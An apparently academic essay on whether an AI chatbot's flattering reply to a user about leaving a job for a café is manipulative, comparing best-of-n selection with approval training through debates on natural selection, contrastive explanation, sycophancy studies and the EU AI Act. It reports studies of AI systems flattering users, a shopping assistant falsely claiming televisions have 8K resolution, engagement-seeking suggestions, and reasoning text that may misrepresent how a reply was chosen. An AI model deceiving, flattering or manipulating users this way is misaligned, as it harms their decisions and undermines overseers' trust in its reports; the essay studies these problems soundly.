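Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides optimisation into two clusters. A selection process can try many options, gets feedback on each and outputs one at the end. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, has only one path through the world and must steer using what its sensors report. The most basic selection process is a filter, which accepts some elements and rejects others in one pass, and best-of-16 is a filter. A trained model that samples one reply is more like a controller, since each token it adds limits what can sensibly follow. Demski observes that people often design controllers by means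 of a search, and that they commonly use reinforcement learning to produce an effective agent rather than as the agent itself. Route C fits this pattern, because a selection process produced the controller that now writes the reply.

Demski does not limit the word "optimisation" to selection, and a generation-time theorist should hesitate to limit "manipulation" to it. A practised flatterer who watches a listener's face and adjusts each sentence steers the listener without ever comparing finished speeches. A chatbot could do the same in a long conversation about the café by adjusting to the user's replies. If such steering can be manipulative, a message can be tainted without any comparison among drafts.

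Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, applies the distinction to reinforcement learning. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever an AI system puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the system to do so, which mostly concern rubbish and need not concern the button. Turner sees no reason why the resulting system would try to seize the button. Training does select for high reward, but this does not show that the system would seek reward, because training selects equally for whatever reliably accompanies it. If a system is rewarded for reaching a goal that is the only red object in the room, training also selects for reaching red objects.

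In approval training, pleasing the reader is one correlate of reward. A model could therefore learn to aim at pleasing the person it is talking to without aiming at reward, and the aim of pleasing is the one that matters for manipulation. Turner expects trained systems to pursue some "historical correlate of reward". The argument makes it less likely that the café reply is an attempt to get reward, but no less likely that it is an attempt to get the user's approval.

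Turner also limited the claim to one family of methods, called policy-gradient methods, and had not analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already learned from text about rewards and machines that seek them, so it may already contain reward-directed computations that reinforcement learning can strengthen. *When is reward ever the optimization target* relays the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. In 2026, researchers began to address the question empirically by measuring reward-seeking in language models.

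### The children in the reading class

A case from the philosophy of biology raises another problem for the generation-time view. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober describes a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admissions test explains why the class consists of readers, but not why any one child can read. To explain that, one would look to the child's parents, teachers and practice. Sober thought natural selection was like the test. It may explain why a population consists of long-necked giraffes, but not why a particular giraffe has a long neck. Philosophers call this the negative view of selection, and its opponents hold the positive view.

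In best-of-16, a scorer picks one of sixteen drafts that are already written. Suppose it picks the seventh, which opens with praise. That draft would have opened with praise even if the scorer had preferred plain openings, though the user would then have read a different draft. *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* (Witteveen 2019) gives an example with the same structure. Rose's preference for blue eyes explains why all her partners have been blue-eyed, but not why her current partner, Thom, is blue-eyed, because his eyes were blue before they met. On this reasoning, the scorer explains why the program sent the seventh draft but does not help explain what the draft contains.

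Training is more like teaching the children to read, since it changes the model that writes the drafts. In the earlier figures, one base-model draft in ten opened with praise. Under route B, the seventh draft therefore had a 10% chance of opening that way, and the scorer could not change that. If training has raised the share to 81%, the only draft in route C had an 81% chance. So if taint requires that an effect on people explain a message's content, training can taint a message and choosing among drafts cannot, which is the opposite of the generation-time view.

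Sober later sharpened the argument by treating an explanation as an answer to why one thing happened rather than another. *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch 2012) quotes his example: Sober's sweet tooth explains why the waiter brings him a dessert, but not why the dessert is cake rather than ice cream. Similarly, selection may explain why an organism exists without explaining why it has one trait rather than another. Birch rejects the negative view but agrees on this point. If everything that explained a person's existence also explained each of their traits, one could explain their opposable thumb by saying that their ancestors had benefited from an appendix.

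If the seventh draft of the café reply was chosen for its praise, the appeal of praise explains why the user received that draft. That doesn't necessarily explain why the reply includes the sentence about the lease, which the other 15 drafts may also have contained.

### Selection in many rounds

Karen Neander replied to Sober in 1988, and again in *Pruning the Tree of Life* (1995), that a single admissions test is a poor model of evolution, because evolution is cumulative. Once selection has made a useful variant common, later mutations mostly arise in organisms that already carry it, so combinations turn up that would otherwise have been too improbable to expect. Cumulative selection changes what is likely to arise next as well as sorting what already exists, and Neander concluded that it does help explain why individuals have their traits.

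Training is cumulative in this sense, unlike best-of-*n*. Suppose the most effective reply to people leaving salaried jobs combines three rhetorical touches, each of which appears independently in one base-model draft in a hundred. All three then appear together in one draft in a million, or about one batch of 16 in 62,500. Under route B, those odds stay the same from user to user, because every batch comes from the same base model. But if each touch raises the score by itself, early rounds of training can make each one common, and later rounds then start from a model that often combines them.

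In the café example, training explains more of what a draft contains than one pass through a scorer does, whoever is right about giraffes. Sober allows that development explains an individual's traits, and adjusting a model's parameters is closer to development than to an admissions test. Neander adds that repeated selection explains traits too.

Sober's side answered Neander that if selection had favoured short necks, a different giraffe would have been born, rather than the same giraffe with a shorter neck. This assumes that an organism could not have had different parents, which philosophers call origin essentialism. Patrick Forber, in *On the Explanatory Roles of Natural Selection* (2005), was among those who objected that an account of evolution should not depend on such metaphysical intuitions. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*,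 replied that the positive view also needs assumptions about identity. Anyone who claims that selection explains why this giraffe has a long neck must say which giraffe would have been this one if selection had gone differently.

Birch grants origin essentialism for the sake of argument and attacks a different premise. Defenders of the negative view assume that a cause explains why one thing happened rather than another only if changing that cause would have brought the other about. Suppose leaves on the line in London and a drivers' strike in Paris both prevent a journey from London to Paris. Neither clearing the leaves nor ending the strike would alone have got the traveller there, so by this test neither explains why the traveller is stuck. The test gives equally strange results in biology. Suppose a moth is dark because its parents carried the gene for dark wings, and pale moths in that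 place never live long enough to breed. If its parents had been pale, the moth would not have existed, so by this test their genes don't explain why it is dark rather than pale.

Tests of this kind also cause trouble for definitions of optimisation. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts thought experiments that philosophers use against the idea that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. Its cases contain real optimisers that do not raise the quantity they optimise above what it would have been without them. A similar case could arise in route B. If a second filter would send a flattering draft whenever the first scorer did not, removing the first scorer would make no difference to the user, even though that scorer had picked the praise for its effect.

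Birch prefers a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens, in which one constructs the most plausible story where the alternative happens, then looks for the events that would have had to be different. The leaves and the strike both qualify. Natural selection also qualifies when one asks why a fish has gills rather than lungs, if any plausible route to a lunged version of that fish passes through intermediate forms that selection would have removed. Witteveen considers this the only objection to the negative view that had not been convincingly answered, but argues that it too misconstrues contrastive explanation.

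Even if Birch is right, the scorer in this procedure does not help explain why the seventh draft opens as it does. That draft would most plausibly have opened plainly if the random draw of tokens had come out differently. The scorer would not have to change, because the program produces low-scoring drafts as easily as high-scoring ones and just doesn't send them. A model after long training is more like the fish. If hundreds of rounds have made blunt openings very rare, a plausible scenario in which the model opens bluntly will probably include different ratings.

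### What the scorer does explain

A defender of the generation-time view can answer that a draft on a server influences nobody. The user might be wronged by reading praise instead of a plain opening, and the scorer does help explain why that happens. An example from Helgeson shows what is at stake. Suppose Helgeson claims to have arrived at work at 9:00 rather than 9:30 because of waking up that morning instead of dying in the night. As evidence, Helgeson describes security footage of someone walking in at 9:30 in the history where Helgeson died. The explanation fails because the person in the footage is a colleague, Charlotte.

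If the scorer had preferred plain openings, a different draft would have arrived instead of the seventh, like Charlotte in place of Helgeson. But the user is like someone waiting at the door, who cares a great deal who comes through it. The user is also the same person either way, and would probably have read a plain opening if the scorer had preferred one, so the scorer passes even the strict test that defenders of the negative view apply.

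Whether an effect on people explains the praise in "this message" depends on what would count as the same message if events had gone differently. If a message is a string of words, neither the scorer nor the training explains why it opens with praise, because a string without praise would be a different message. If it is a particular draft, such as the seventh, training can explain its opening but the scorer cannot. If it is whatever reply the user receives at this point in the conversation, both can explain it. The generation-time view requires that the scorer explain the praise and that training not explain it, but none of these readings has that result.

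The biologists' dispute may have a similar source. Cheng argues in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection* that the two sides are trying to explain different facts, and that both are reasonable to ask about. Cheng still thinks the negative view is false as a universal claim, citing symbiosis, gene transfer between organisms other than by descent, and selection at the level of genes.

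If routes B and C don't differ in what explains the praise, a defender of this view has to find the difference in the operator's conduct. The operator of route B had a draft that mentioned the user's inexperience and withheld it. Withholding it is a more definite act than deploying a model that happened not to write such a draft, and the operator could have prevented it by switching off the scorer for this conversation. These differences are real and may justify closer scrutiny of route B, but they don't show that route C is untainted.

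Training can also influence messages more than choosing among drafts does. Choosing between two drafts with a scorer that always prefers praise raises the share of messages with praise from 10% to 19%, while training in the example raises it to 81%. Yet on the generation-time view, only the first chatbot's praise can be tainted. On that view, a developer could avoid taint by using the scorer throughout training and removing it at launch. It is hard to see how this would benefit users, who would still read the same kind of praise.

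### Drafts inside a single response

Many chatbots now run on reasoning models, which produce working text before the reply. This text may contain a plan, a calculation or a rough version of the answer, and the user may see none of it. Given the café message, a reasoning model could draft one opening that praises the plan and another that goes straight to the risks, predict that the second might put the user off, and continue with the first. It would have sampled only once, producing one unbroken sequence of tokens, with no separate scorer and no batch of 16 replies. But it would still have chosen between two drafts by predicting how this user would react.

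Someone who holds that only choosing among drafts taints a message should treat this as selection, because it has all the features that made route B suspect. Demski gives the example of a chess program, which looks like a controller from outside because it plays one game in which every move counts, but which finds each move by searching through many possible moves. A later post on the same distinction, *Control vs Selection*, gives the example of someone who considers a few blueprints in their head and builds only one house.

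Once the comparison can be this informal, it is hard to say where it begins. The model might write out both openings in full, or only note, before writing any of the reply, that a warm tone would go down better than a blunt one. It might write just "be encouraging", with no alternative mentioned. A model with no working text still assigns a probability to every possible next token, which in a loose sense ranks the alternatives. This ranking cannot be enough to count as selection, or route A would count too. In route A the probabilities are only estimates of how people tend to continue a text, whereas approval training shifts them toward what people liked.

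The resources needed to evaluate options further blur the line between choosing among drafts and training. Demski notes that as evaluation takes more resources, a search gradually turns into control, until one can't evaluate any options and has to produce a single one and try to make it good. A developer faces roughly this trade-off. A crude model may need 16 drafts to produce a charming reply where a better-trained one needs two, and with enough training the first attempt will do. It would be odd if the taint vanished when the number of drafts fell from two to one, since the reply would still be charming.

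Looking for a search inside the model may not settle the matter. Filan wanted a definition that would let people check an algorithm for optimisation without running it, but wrote in a later review that, as far as Filan knew, nobody had developed one.

The purpose of the comparison matters more than where it takes place. A reasoning model may also draft two versions and reject one because it misstates the terms of the lease. The procedure is the same, and a careful adviser should do this. The comparison of openings was suspect because it was based on how the user would react, and training affects which standard the model applies. If raters preferred replies that followed from working text about keeping people happy, reinforcement learning strengthened the habit of comparing drafts on that basis. The training history in route C then affects the reply through a comparison like the one in route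 B, and any judgment of the reply has to consider both.

The working text is also uncertain evidence of how the model arrived at its reply. It might compare two openings at length when the model would have opened with praise regardless, or omit the consideration that made the difference. An auditor of route B can read the scores that determined which draft the user received, but an auditor of a reasoning model has only the model's own account, which the training under suspicion may also have shaped.

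## The view that taint attaches to particular features, by degrees

On the feature-by-feature view, there is no single answer to whether the café chatbot's reply was selected for effect. As with Sober's dessert, what explains one feature may not explain another. Approval ratings may largely explain why the reply opens with praise but have almost nothing to do with why it mentions the lease.

### Why this rather than that?

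In a question of the form "why this rather than that?", philosophers call "that" the foil. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it happened in India rather than in another country that also had a drought. Lipton proposes that a cause explains a contrast if it made the difference between the event and its foil.

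Questions of this kind have different answers for different features of the café reply. It probably opens with praise, rather than plainly, because people like praise. It mentions the savings and the lease rather than the user's inexperience, perhaps because people dislike hearing that they are inexperienced. But the best explanation for why it warns that the lease may outlast the café, rather than promising that the lease will lapse, is that leases often do outlast businesses and the model learned this in pretraining.

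Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* surveys a dispute between philosophers who think all scientific explanations are contrastive and those who think none really are. The feature-by-feature view needs only the weaker claim that nobody can call a feature tainted without some idea of what the reply would otherwise have contained.

### Two copies of one model

On this view, a feature of a reply is tainted if it would appear less often were the effect signal replaced with one that rewards accuracy or the reader's understanding, with the base model and prompt unchanged. The test compares frequencies because sampling varies the reply. If a feature appears in a share *p* of replies under the effect signal and in a smaller share *q* under the replacement, its degree of taint is (*p* − *q*) / *p*. If *q* is at least as large as *p*, the feature is untainted.

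With invented figures for the replacement signal, the café reply might come out like this:

| Feature of the reply | Approval signal | Replacement signal | Degree of taint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with praise | 81% | 12% | 85% |
| Mentions the lease | 70% | 90% | none |
| Mentions the savings | 75% | 90% | none |
| Leaves out the user's inexperience | 95% | 40% | 58% |

On this view, the praise is badly tainted and the two risks are not. The omission is also tainted, although it isn't a fault in any sentence of the reply. A correct sum would be untainted, or very nearly, because a training signal for accuracy would also reward the answer 408. The view therefore avoids most of the inheritance view's overbreadth.

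The test extends Klenk's suggestion of comparing a reply with the one that would have resulted from aiming to reveal reasons. Nobody can simply give a trained model a different aim, but a developer can give it a different training signal, so people could carry out Klenk's thought experiment as an actual test. The test also shows where the replies differ, so a difference in the opening counts against the opening but not against the sentence about the lease.

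Models suit this kind of comparison better than people do. Lipton remarks that the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself in a world where the effect did not occur. Nobody can observe such a world, so scientists look for a similar case in this one. A developer can get closer to the ideal by training two copies of a base model on different signals.

Liang, Hu and colleagues did nearly this in *RLHS* (2025). They trained small language models as shopping assistants that could see product features the customer could not. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and another from ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. In one of their examples, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. The first version falsely claims that two do, while the second says that none does.

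In their experiment with 200 people, the two versions received almost the same immediate satisfaction ratings, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. But on a scale where buying an unsuitable product scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0, customers averaged −0.16 with the first version and 0.43 with the second. The false claim about resolution fails the test because it disappeared when the signal changed. However, the new signal was still a form of approval, and a larger language model stood in for the raters during training. The experiment shows the effect of delaying approval, which is not quite the same as replacing approval with accuracy.

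### Different signals taint different features

If a developer pays raters to check facts, their approval is close to the replacement signal, so the two would produce similar replies and few features would fail. A thumbs-up from the person who wants to open the café is more likely to favour the praise.

The verdicts could reverse if the developer measured changes in users' opinions and rewarded the model for them, for example whenever a user decided to keep their job. Training would then favour the risks that frighten people most, in the most frightening wording, and might eliminate the praise. The same sentence about the lease could fail the test in this chatbot and pass in the other.

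Even among approval ratings, the preference for agreement varies widely by source. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far replies in three collections of human comparisons agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, where paid crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves, the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply was 10.6 percentage points higher than the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew annotators from five countries to study diverse values.

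Much of that agreement was deserved, because the user was right. The gap is more telling for moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. There it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred the reply that agreed less. Agreement with a user who is in the wrong would probably fail the test in a model trained on Chatbot Arena, but might well pass in one trained on Community Alignment. This is a prediction, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the choices without training models on them.

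Approval of other features varies too. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scores how strongly a collection favours a trait. Politeness scores 0.14 and 0.15 in the MultiPref and PRISM collections, but 0.01 in general arena data. Longer replies score well in all three. We can therefore infer rather little about which of a model's habits are suspect from the fact that its developer trained it on human approval.

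Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that if most users in a collection are right, annotators may reward agreement for good reasons, and the model may still learn that agreement in general brings reward. Its later flattery would then fail the test even though no annotator had fallen for flattery. That verdict is right if taint depends on what explains the reply, but too harsh if taint requires exploiting a human weakness.

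### Whose reaction counts?

When a paid rater prefers one reply to another, that preference is, strictly speaking, an effect on the rater and not on the eventual listener. It can still satisfy Pepp and colleagues' condition if rater and listener respond similarly to the feature in question. Clear sentences help both in much the same way. Praise for leaving a job may affect them differently, because the rater has no job at stake and can only imagine being praised for leaving it.

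Some evidence suggests that the rater's role matters. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on their own conversations, the preference for agreeable replies rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. Among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, who were acting as users, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The two collections also contain different prompts and replies, so the rater's role may not fully explain the difference.

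A rater can also set personal taste aside and judge what would serve the user, as a nurse might when choosing leaflets for patients. In approving a message on that basis, the rater predicts that it will be good for the listener. If such approval shaped the sentence about the lease, the aim of revealing reasons is part of that sentence's history, and the sentence should pass.

The rater may be a language model rather than a person. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of replies that differed mainly in how much they flattered the user. People chose the more flattering reply about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. If a developer trained a chatbot on those judges' choices, much of its flattery would come from what the judges favour rather than from any effect on people. A causal-history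 view would have trouble calling that part of the flattery tainted, though the flattery would be just as bad for users.

Even the listener's own approval can fail to reflect a message's effect on them, because the effect continues after the rating. A user who gives the café reply a thumbs-up, for example, does so before signing the lease. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) makes the general point that judgements collected during a conversation may mislead when the consequences come later. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, satisfaction with the first shopping assistant fell to 2.65 once buyers learned whether the product met their needs, while satisfaction with the second hardly changed.

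### Praise changes how the risks sound

The test treats the praise and the risks as separate features, but users read them together. A user who has just read that the plan is brave and carefully thought out may take the warning about savings as a formality. The same praise might instead keep a nervous user reading long enough to reach the warning. Either way, failing the praise and passing the risks is misleading, because it implies that each affected the user independently.

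The ratings do not separate the features either. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, observe that options usually differ in many ways at once, so a choice does not reveal which difference mattered. People use common sense to infer which one did. They assume that a student who chose Brown University over Penn State preferred small classes rather than a name earlier in the alphabet. The standard preference model has no such common sense built in.

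Their remedy is to have a language model propose reasons for choosing each option, condense those reasons into a few named dimensions, and fit people's preferences along those dimensions. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 participants each, this improved predictions of choices that weren't used to fit the model. It is harder with chatbot replies, where fifteen named dimensions captured only about 6% of the variation, compared with 14% to 17% in the other domains they tried.

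Bharadwaj and colleagues separate features more directly. They have a language model rewrite a reply to add a feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions carry the marks of rewriting. This isolates the feature only roughly. In one pair they print, on the benefits of exercise, the flattering version also loses the words "as shown by research".

The best answer to this objection is to count combinations of features as features too. One can then ask why the reply has praise followed by risks, rather than risks alone, and whether a signal for understanding would have produced that sequence. If the praise leads readers to discount the warning, the combination fails, even though the warning would pass by itself. But ten features form 45 pairs and more than a thousand combinations of two or more, so somebody has to decide which are worth testing.

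### Which signal should replace it?

"Accuracy or understanding" covers two signals that can give different results. If the replacement rewards accuracy, the omission of the user's inexperience might pass, because a fact-checker would have no reason to prefer a reply with three true risks to one with two. If the replacement rewards how well users can describe their own situation afterwards, the omission probably fails, but the praise might even pass if encouraged readers take in more.

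*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes a similar difficulty with recommender systems. To measure a recommender's effect on people, we need to know what they would have been like without it. But "without it" could mean random recommendations, posts in chronological order, a competitor's system or no platform at all, and choosing among these is partly a value judgement.

Lipton's account suggests a reply. A question with a definite foil can have a definite answer, and the foil depends on what the questioner wants to know. If a car is belching black smoke, a complete list of the causes would not help the driver much, because many of them are also needed for the car to run. The driver should ask why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Someone worried about manipulation likewise has a foil in mind, which is what a good adviser would say. Klenk's theory makes this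 foil more definite, since revealing reasons to the user is closer to promoting understanding than to merely being accurate.

This makes the choice principled, but it also means that people with different theories of manipulation will reach different verdicts from the same experiment. Understanding is also an effect on the listener, so a signal that measures it is, in a broad sense, another record of effect. If selecting for any effect at all were a defect, the replacement signal would be as bad as the original. So this view, like the inheritance view, must specify which kinds of influence count as a defect.

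### How much is "partly"?

The word "partly" in Pepp and colleagues' condition sets no minimum. Training adjusts parameters that many features share, so changing the signal would probably change the frequency of nearly every feature a little. If the model gives the correct sum, 408, in 99.1% of replies under approval training and in 99.0% under the replacement, that answer has a degree of taint of about 0.1%. This view is then too broad in the same way as the inheritance view, though to a much smaller degree.

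Real contributions can also be small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of one small model against a language-model judge, changing only the judge's instructions. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, one set of instructions emphasised the value and another its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained for the values agreed inappropriately with users 39.88% of the time, those trained for the opposites 36.93%, and a model trained with neutral instructions 37.89%. The degree of taint is about 7% measured against the opposites and 5% against the neutral model. The researchers had picked values likely to produce an effect.

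The obvious repair is a threshold, but then a small difference in a model that nobody deployed could decide whether a user was wronged, which is hard to believe. A feature might count as tainted only if the replacement signal would remove at least half of its occurrences. In the café table, the praise and the omission would then be tainted and everything else would pass. But if the replacement model left out the user's inexperience in 48% of replies instead of 40%, the omission's score would fall from 58% to just under 50%, and the omission would pass too.

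The threshold is arbitrary in the way a speed limit is. People accept speed limits because drivers and police need a line somewhere, not because they think driving becomes wrong at exactly that speed, and a defender should not claim that kind of exactness for this threshold. A defender should instead treat the degree of taint as basic and let the threshold vary with the decision. A developer choosing which habits to retrain could act on 10%, while a regulator considering a fine might want far more. On this view, there is then no general answer to whether a message is tainted.

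It is also unclear what a degree of taint means for a single reply. Out of 100 replies from the approval-trained model, 81 open with praise, and the replacement would have produced only 12 that did. At least 69 of the 81 users, or 85%, therefore read praise they would not otherwise have read. Perhaps each of the 81 openings is 85% tainted. Or perhaps most are wholly tainted and the rest are clean, in which case 85% is only the chance that a particular user's opening was tainted.

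## The view that the model and its maker should be judged, not the message's history

On the system-level view, training history taints no message, so the puzzle over the 81 openings does not arise. The view holds that once we know how a model behaves now, facts about how it came to behave that way add nothing to the case against any of its replies. It also holds that if it was wrong to train a chatbot on engagement, the wrong lies in the developer's policy of training and releasing it, not in the messages it writes.

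### Identical parameters, different pasts

A trained chatbot and a model whose randomly generated parameters happen to match the chatbot's assign the same probability to every possible reply. With W for the parameters, X for the prompt and H for the training history:

P(reply | W, X, H) = P(reply | W, X)

Philosophers of science say that W and X "screen off" H from the reply. The history helps predict the reply only for someone who does not fully know the parameters and the prompt. Anyone who has both could calculate the probability of the café reply without any record of the training.

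The equation holds only if W and X cover everything that affects the reply. Some chatbots store facts from earlier conversations and add them to the prompt, so X has to include those facts. In route B the reply also depends on the scorer and the number of drafts. The view therefore judges the whole system that turns the user's message into a reply, including any scorer, and not just the model.

History can still be evidence about the present system. An auditor who learns that a developer rewarded long conversations has a reason to look for replies that needlessly prolong them. With enough testing, the auditor can rely on the results and ignore the history. But if a model discourages users from seeing a lawyer in one conversation out of 10,000, 1,000 test conversations have about a 90% chance of missing the habit. What the developer rewarded may then be the best clue that the habit exists.

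A defender of a causal-history view can accept the equation and deny that it removes the history from the explanation. Suppose a con artist writes an email and schedules it for next month. Once the email is queued, the stored text screens off the con artist's plan, so the plan makes no further difference to what the victim will read. The plan is still the reason the victim reads those words. An intermediate state screens off any cause that works entirely through it. The equation therefore holds whether the history shaped every parameter or none, and it can't be used to determine which. Pepp and colleagues' condition is about why a behaviour occurs, and citing the parameters' values leaves open why they have those values.

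That reply seems right about causation. The system-level view also depends on the moral premise that distant causes cannot make one message morally better than another if both have the same words and come from systems with the same dispositions.

One argument for the premise is that a user who learns that training made praise more common would probably want to know whether the praise is evidence that their plan is sound. That depends on how often the present model praises sound and poor plans. If it praises 81% of both, its praise is no evidence about this plan. If it praises 90% of sound plans and 30% of poor ones, praise is three times as likely when the plan is sound, so a user who began with even odds should now put the chance that the plan is sound at 75%. An auditor could measure these rates by sending the model a few hundred plans, without asking how it was trained.

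The con artist's email makes the premise harder to accept. Suppose a charity worker copies some false details by mistake and schedules an email with the same words. Both recipients lose the same amount of money, but only the con artist conned anyone. A system-level theorist can agree and add that the difference lies in what the two senders did, so the con artist can be at fault without the email itself having an extra defect. If that is right, a trained reply's history matters mainly as part of the developer's conduct.

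### Accounts with no condition on history

Under several existing theories of manipulation, whether influence is manipulative doesn't depend on where it came from. Anne Barnhill (2014) counts influence as manipulative if it makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that typically go against their own interest. On her account, the praise in the café reply is manipulative if it makes the user more confident than the plan deserves and the user suffers for it, whichever of the four routes produced it. Allen Wood, also in 2014, held that manipulation works by circumventing or subverting a person's rational decision-making. On his account, whether the praise is manipulative depends on how it affects the user's thinking, not on the route that produced it.

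The philosopher Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, developed a test of this kind specifically for AI. It counts a statement as manipulative if it tends to move a person's behaviour further from what they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have seen all the publicly available information relevant to the choice and have had adequate time to think. Tarsney does not assume that people in these conditions reason well. The conditions are modest so that researchers could create them, or come close, and find out what people endorse without deciding for them what is good for them.

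Suppose the café user would have kept the job if the chatbot had said nothing, and would regard leaving as the worse choice after reading the figures on how often new cafés fail and thinking for a month. If the reply tends to make the user leave, it is manipulative on Tarsney's account. The same flattering reply is not manipulative if the user would endorse leaving after that reading and thought. The test therefore gives routes A to D the same verdict for any one user, but its verdict on the same words can differ between users.

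Tarsney's test also covers mistakes. If a model is wrong about how commercial leases work, and the error tends to push users towards a choice they would reject on reflection, the reply counts as manipulative even though nothing favoured the error for its effect. People would not normally call a friend manipulative for the same mistake. Tarsney can accept this because the definition is meant to support stricter standards for AI than we apply to each other, and an AI system that misleads people is dangerous whatever goes on inside it. Tarsney allows that a system's mental states might affect whether it is blameworthy. The test is a good guide to which replies people need protection from, but it does not settle whether anyone has wronged the reader.

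*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives a related definition that concerns the means of influence more than the result. Under this definition, an output is manipulative if it is likely to convince people by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Flattery could meet this definition even if the user would have endorsed the resulting choice anyway. Neither definition requires knowledge of the model's training.

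To apply Tarsney's test directly, evaluators would have to find out what people choose without the AI, what they choose after reading its output, and what they endorse in semi-ideal conditions, across many people and subjects. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and developers can easily produce many variants of each one. Tarsney instead proposes training other AI systems to add context to misleading statements and to flag models, companies and campaigns that regularly mislead people.

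Tarsney also proposes labelling AI-generated text with the model, the prompt and the full unedited output. The label treats origin as evidence, since a reader who knows which model wrote a text can apply what others have learned about that model. But it would not reveal selection at generation time. The winning draft in route B is itself an unedited output, so its label could look the same as one on a reply from route C unless the rule also required a record of the 15 rejected drafts.

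### A tilt across a million conversations

Suppose a developer rewards long conversations, and the chatbot goes from suggesting that users chat with it again before seeing an accountant in 10% of business conversations to doing so in 12%. In a million such conversations, about 120,000 users get the suggestion instead of 100,000. The logs may not show which 20,000 are the extra ones. The feature-by-feature view would give the suggestion a degree of taint of one sixth. On the system-level view, the suggestions have no taint, but the developer adopted a bad policy, which caused the rise from 10% to 12%.

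This view explains several things well. The developer can detect the shift and reverse it, while a user who sees one conversation can do neither. The policy can be wrong before launch, when the model has written to no one, and a careless developer was still careless if the training failed. A correct sum poses no problem for the view, since the policy did nothing objectionable to it. The view also accounts for harms that are trivial one at a time. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* raises the possibility that low-level harm to individuals adds up to large-scale harm to society, which is one reason its experiments look for small effects.

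This view offers less to the user who took the suggestion, put off seeing an accountant and signed a ruinous lease. That user can still object to the reply on Barnhill's or Tarsney's grounds. But the user's complaint about the training seems to be the same as that of everyone else who talked to the chatbot, including people who ignored the suggestion or never received it, because the developer exposed them all to the same altered odds of receiving it.

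A casino that slightly weights its roulette wheel treats its players in a similar way. No single spin can be called the crooked one, and a 17 on this wheel looks just like a 17 on an honest wheel. Yet the casino cheats everyone who plays, including the winners, because it presents the wheel as fair. An inheritance theorist might welcome the comparison, since it suggests that a developer could wrong every user in every conversation. But the fault is in the wheel and in what the casino says about it, and it would be odd to call the number 17 tainted. The comparison also gives the misled user a more personal complaint, that the developer presented its advice to them as impartial when it had tilted the odds.

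Compensation remains awkward for this view. If the developer paid a sixth of the loss to everyone who followed the suggestion and suffered for it, the total might be about right. But most of those users would have received the same suggestion without the engagement training, and the rest would get only a sixth of what they lost because of it. On a causal-history view, there is at least a fact about which users the training harmed, even if nobody can find out who they are.

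### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans selling, deploying or using certain AI systems that employ subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

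The phrase "objective or effect" matters for a trained chatbot because, if the effect is enough, a regulator need not show that the developer wanted it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the prohibition applies even without an intention to manipulate. Flattery that a model learned because raters liked it is therefore not exempt merely because nobody planned it. However, the word "purposefully" suggests that intent may be required, and it could revive the dispute over whether a technique can have a purpose because training selected it. If a regulator does try to prove an objective, records of what the developer rewarded would be useful evidence.

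The Act does not forbid the training itself. *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (Privacy World, 2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines the Commission published in February 2025, reports that the Act does not apply to research and development, including training, before a system reaches the market. A developer who trained a chatbot to keep people talking by any means would not have broken the ban if they then deleted it, but might break it by releasing it.

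European law thus fits the first part of the system-level view better than the second. It applies to the system that reaches people, but a bad training policy alone does not violate it, and many such policies may fall below its harm threshold. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* observes that the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes. Being told to chat again before seeing an accountant does most users little harm. The ban also covers significant harm to a group of persons, but thousands of small harms to strangers do not obviously add up to one significant harm to a group.

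### Rules that developers write for their models

Developers have published their own standards. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells them not to flatter users or steer them towards an agenda through psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude tells Claude not to be sycophantic or optimise for engagement or reliance, and to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing is.

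These are mainly rules about conduct. A model could break them just by imitating sales letters, without any approval training, and a model with that training could still follow them. Such rules fit the system-level view, and they are practical because outsiders can check replies against them. But a rule against seeking engagement does not by itself stop a developer from rewarding return visits. Someone who thinks the fault lies in the training policy would want a separate promise from the developer about what it rewards.

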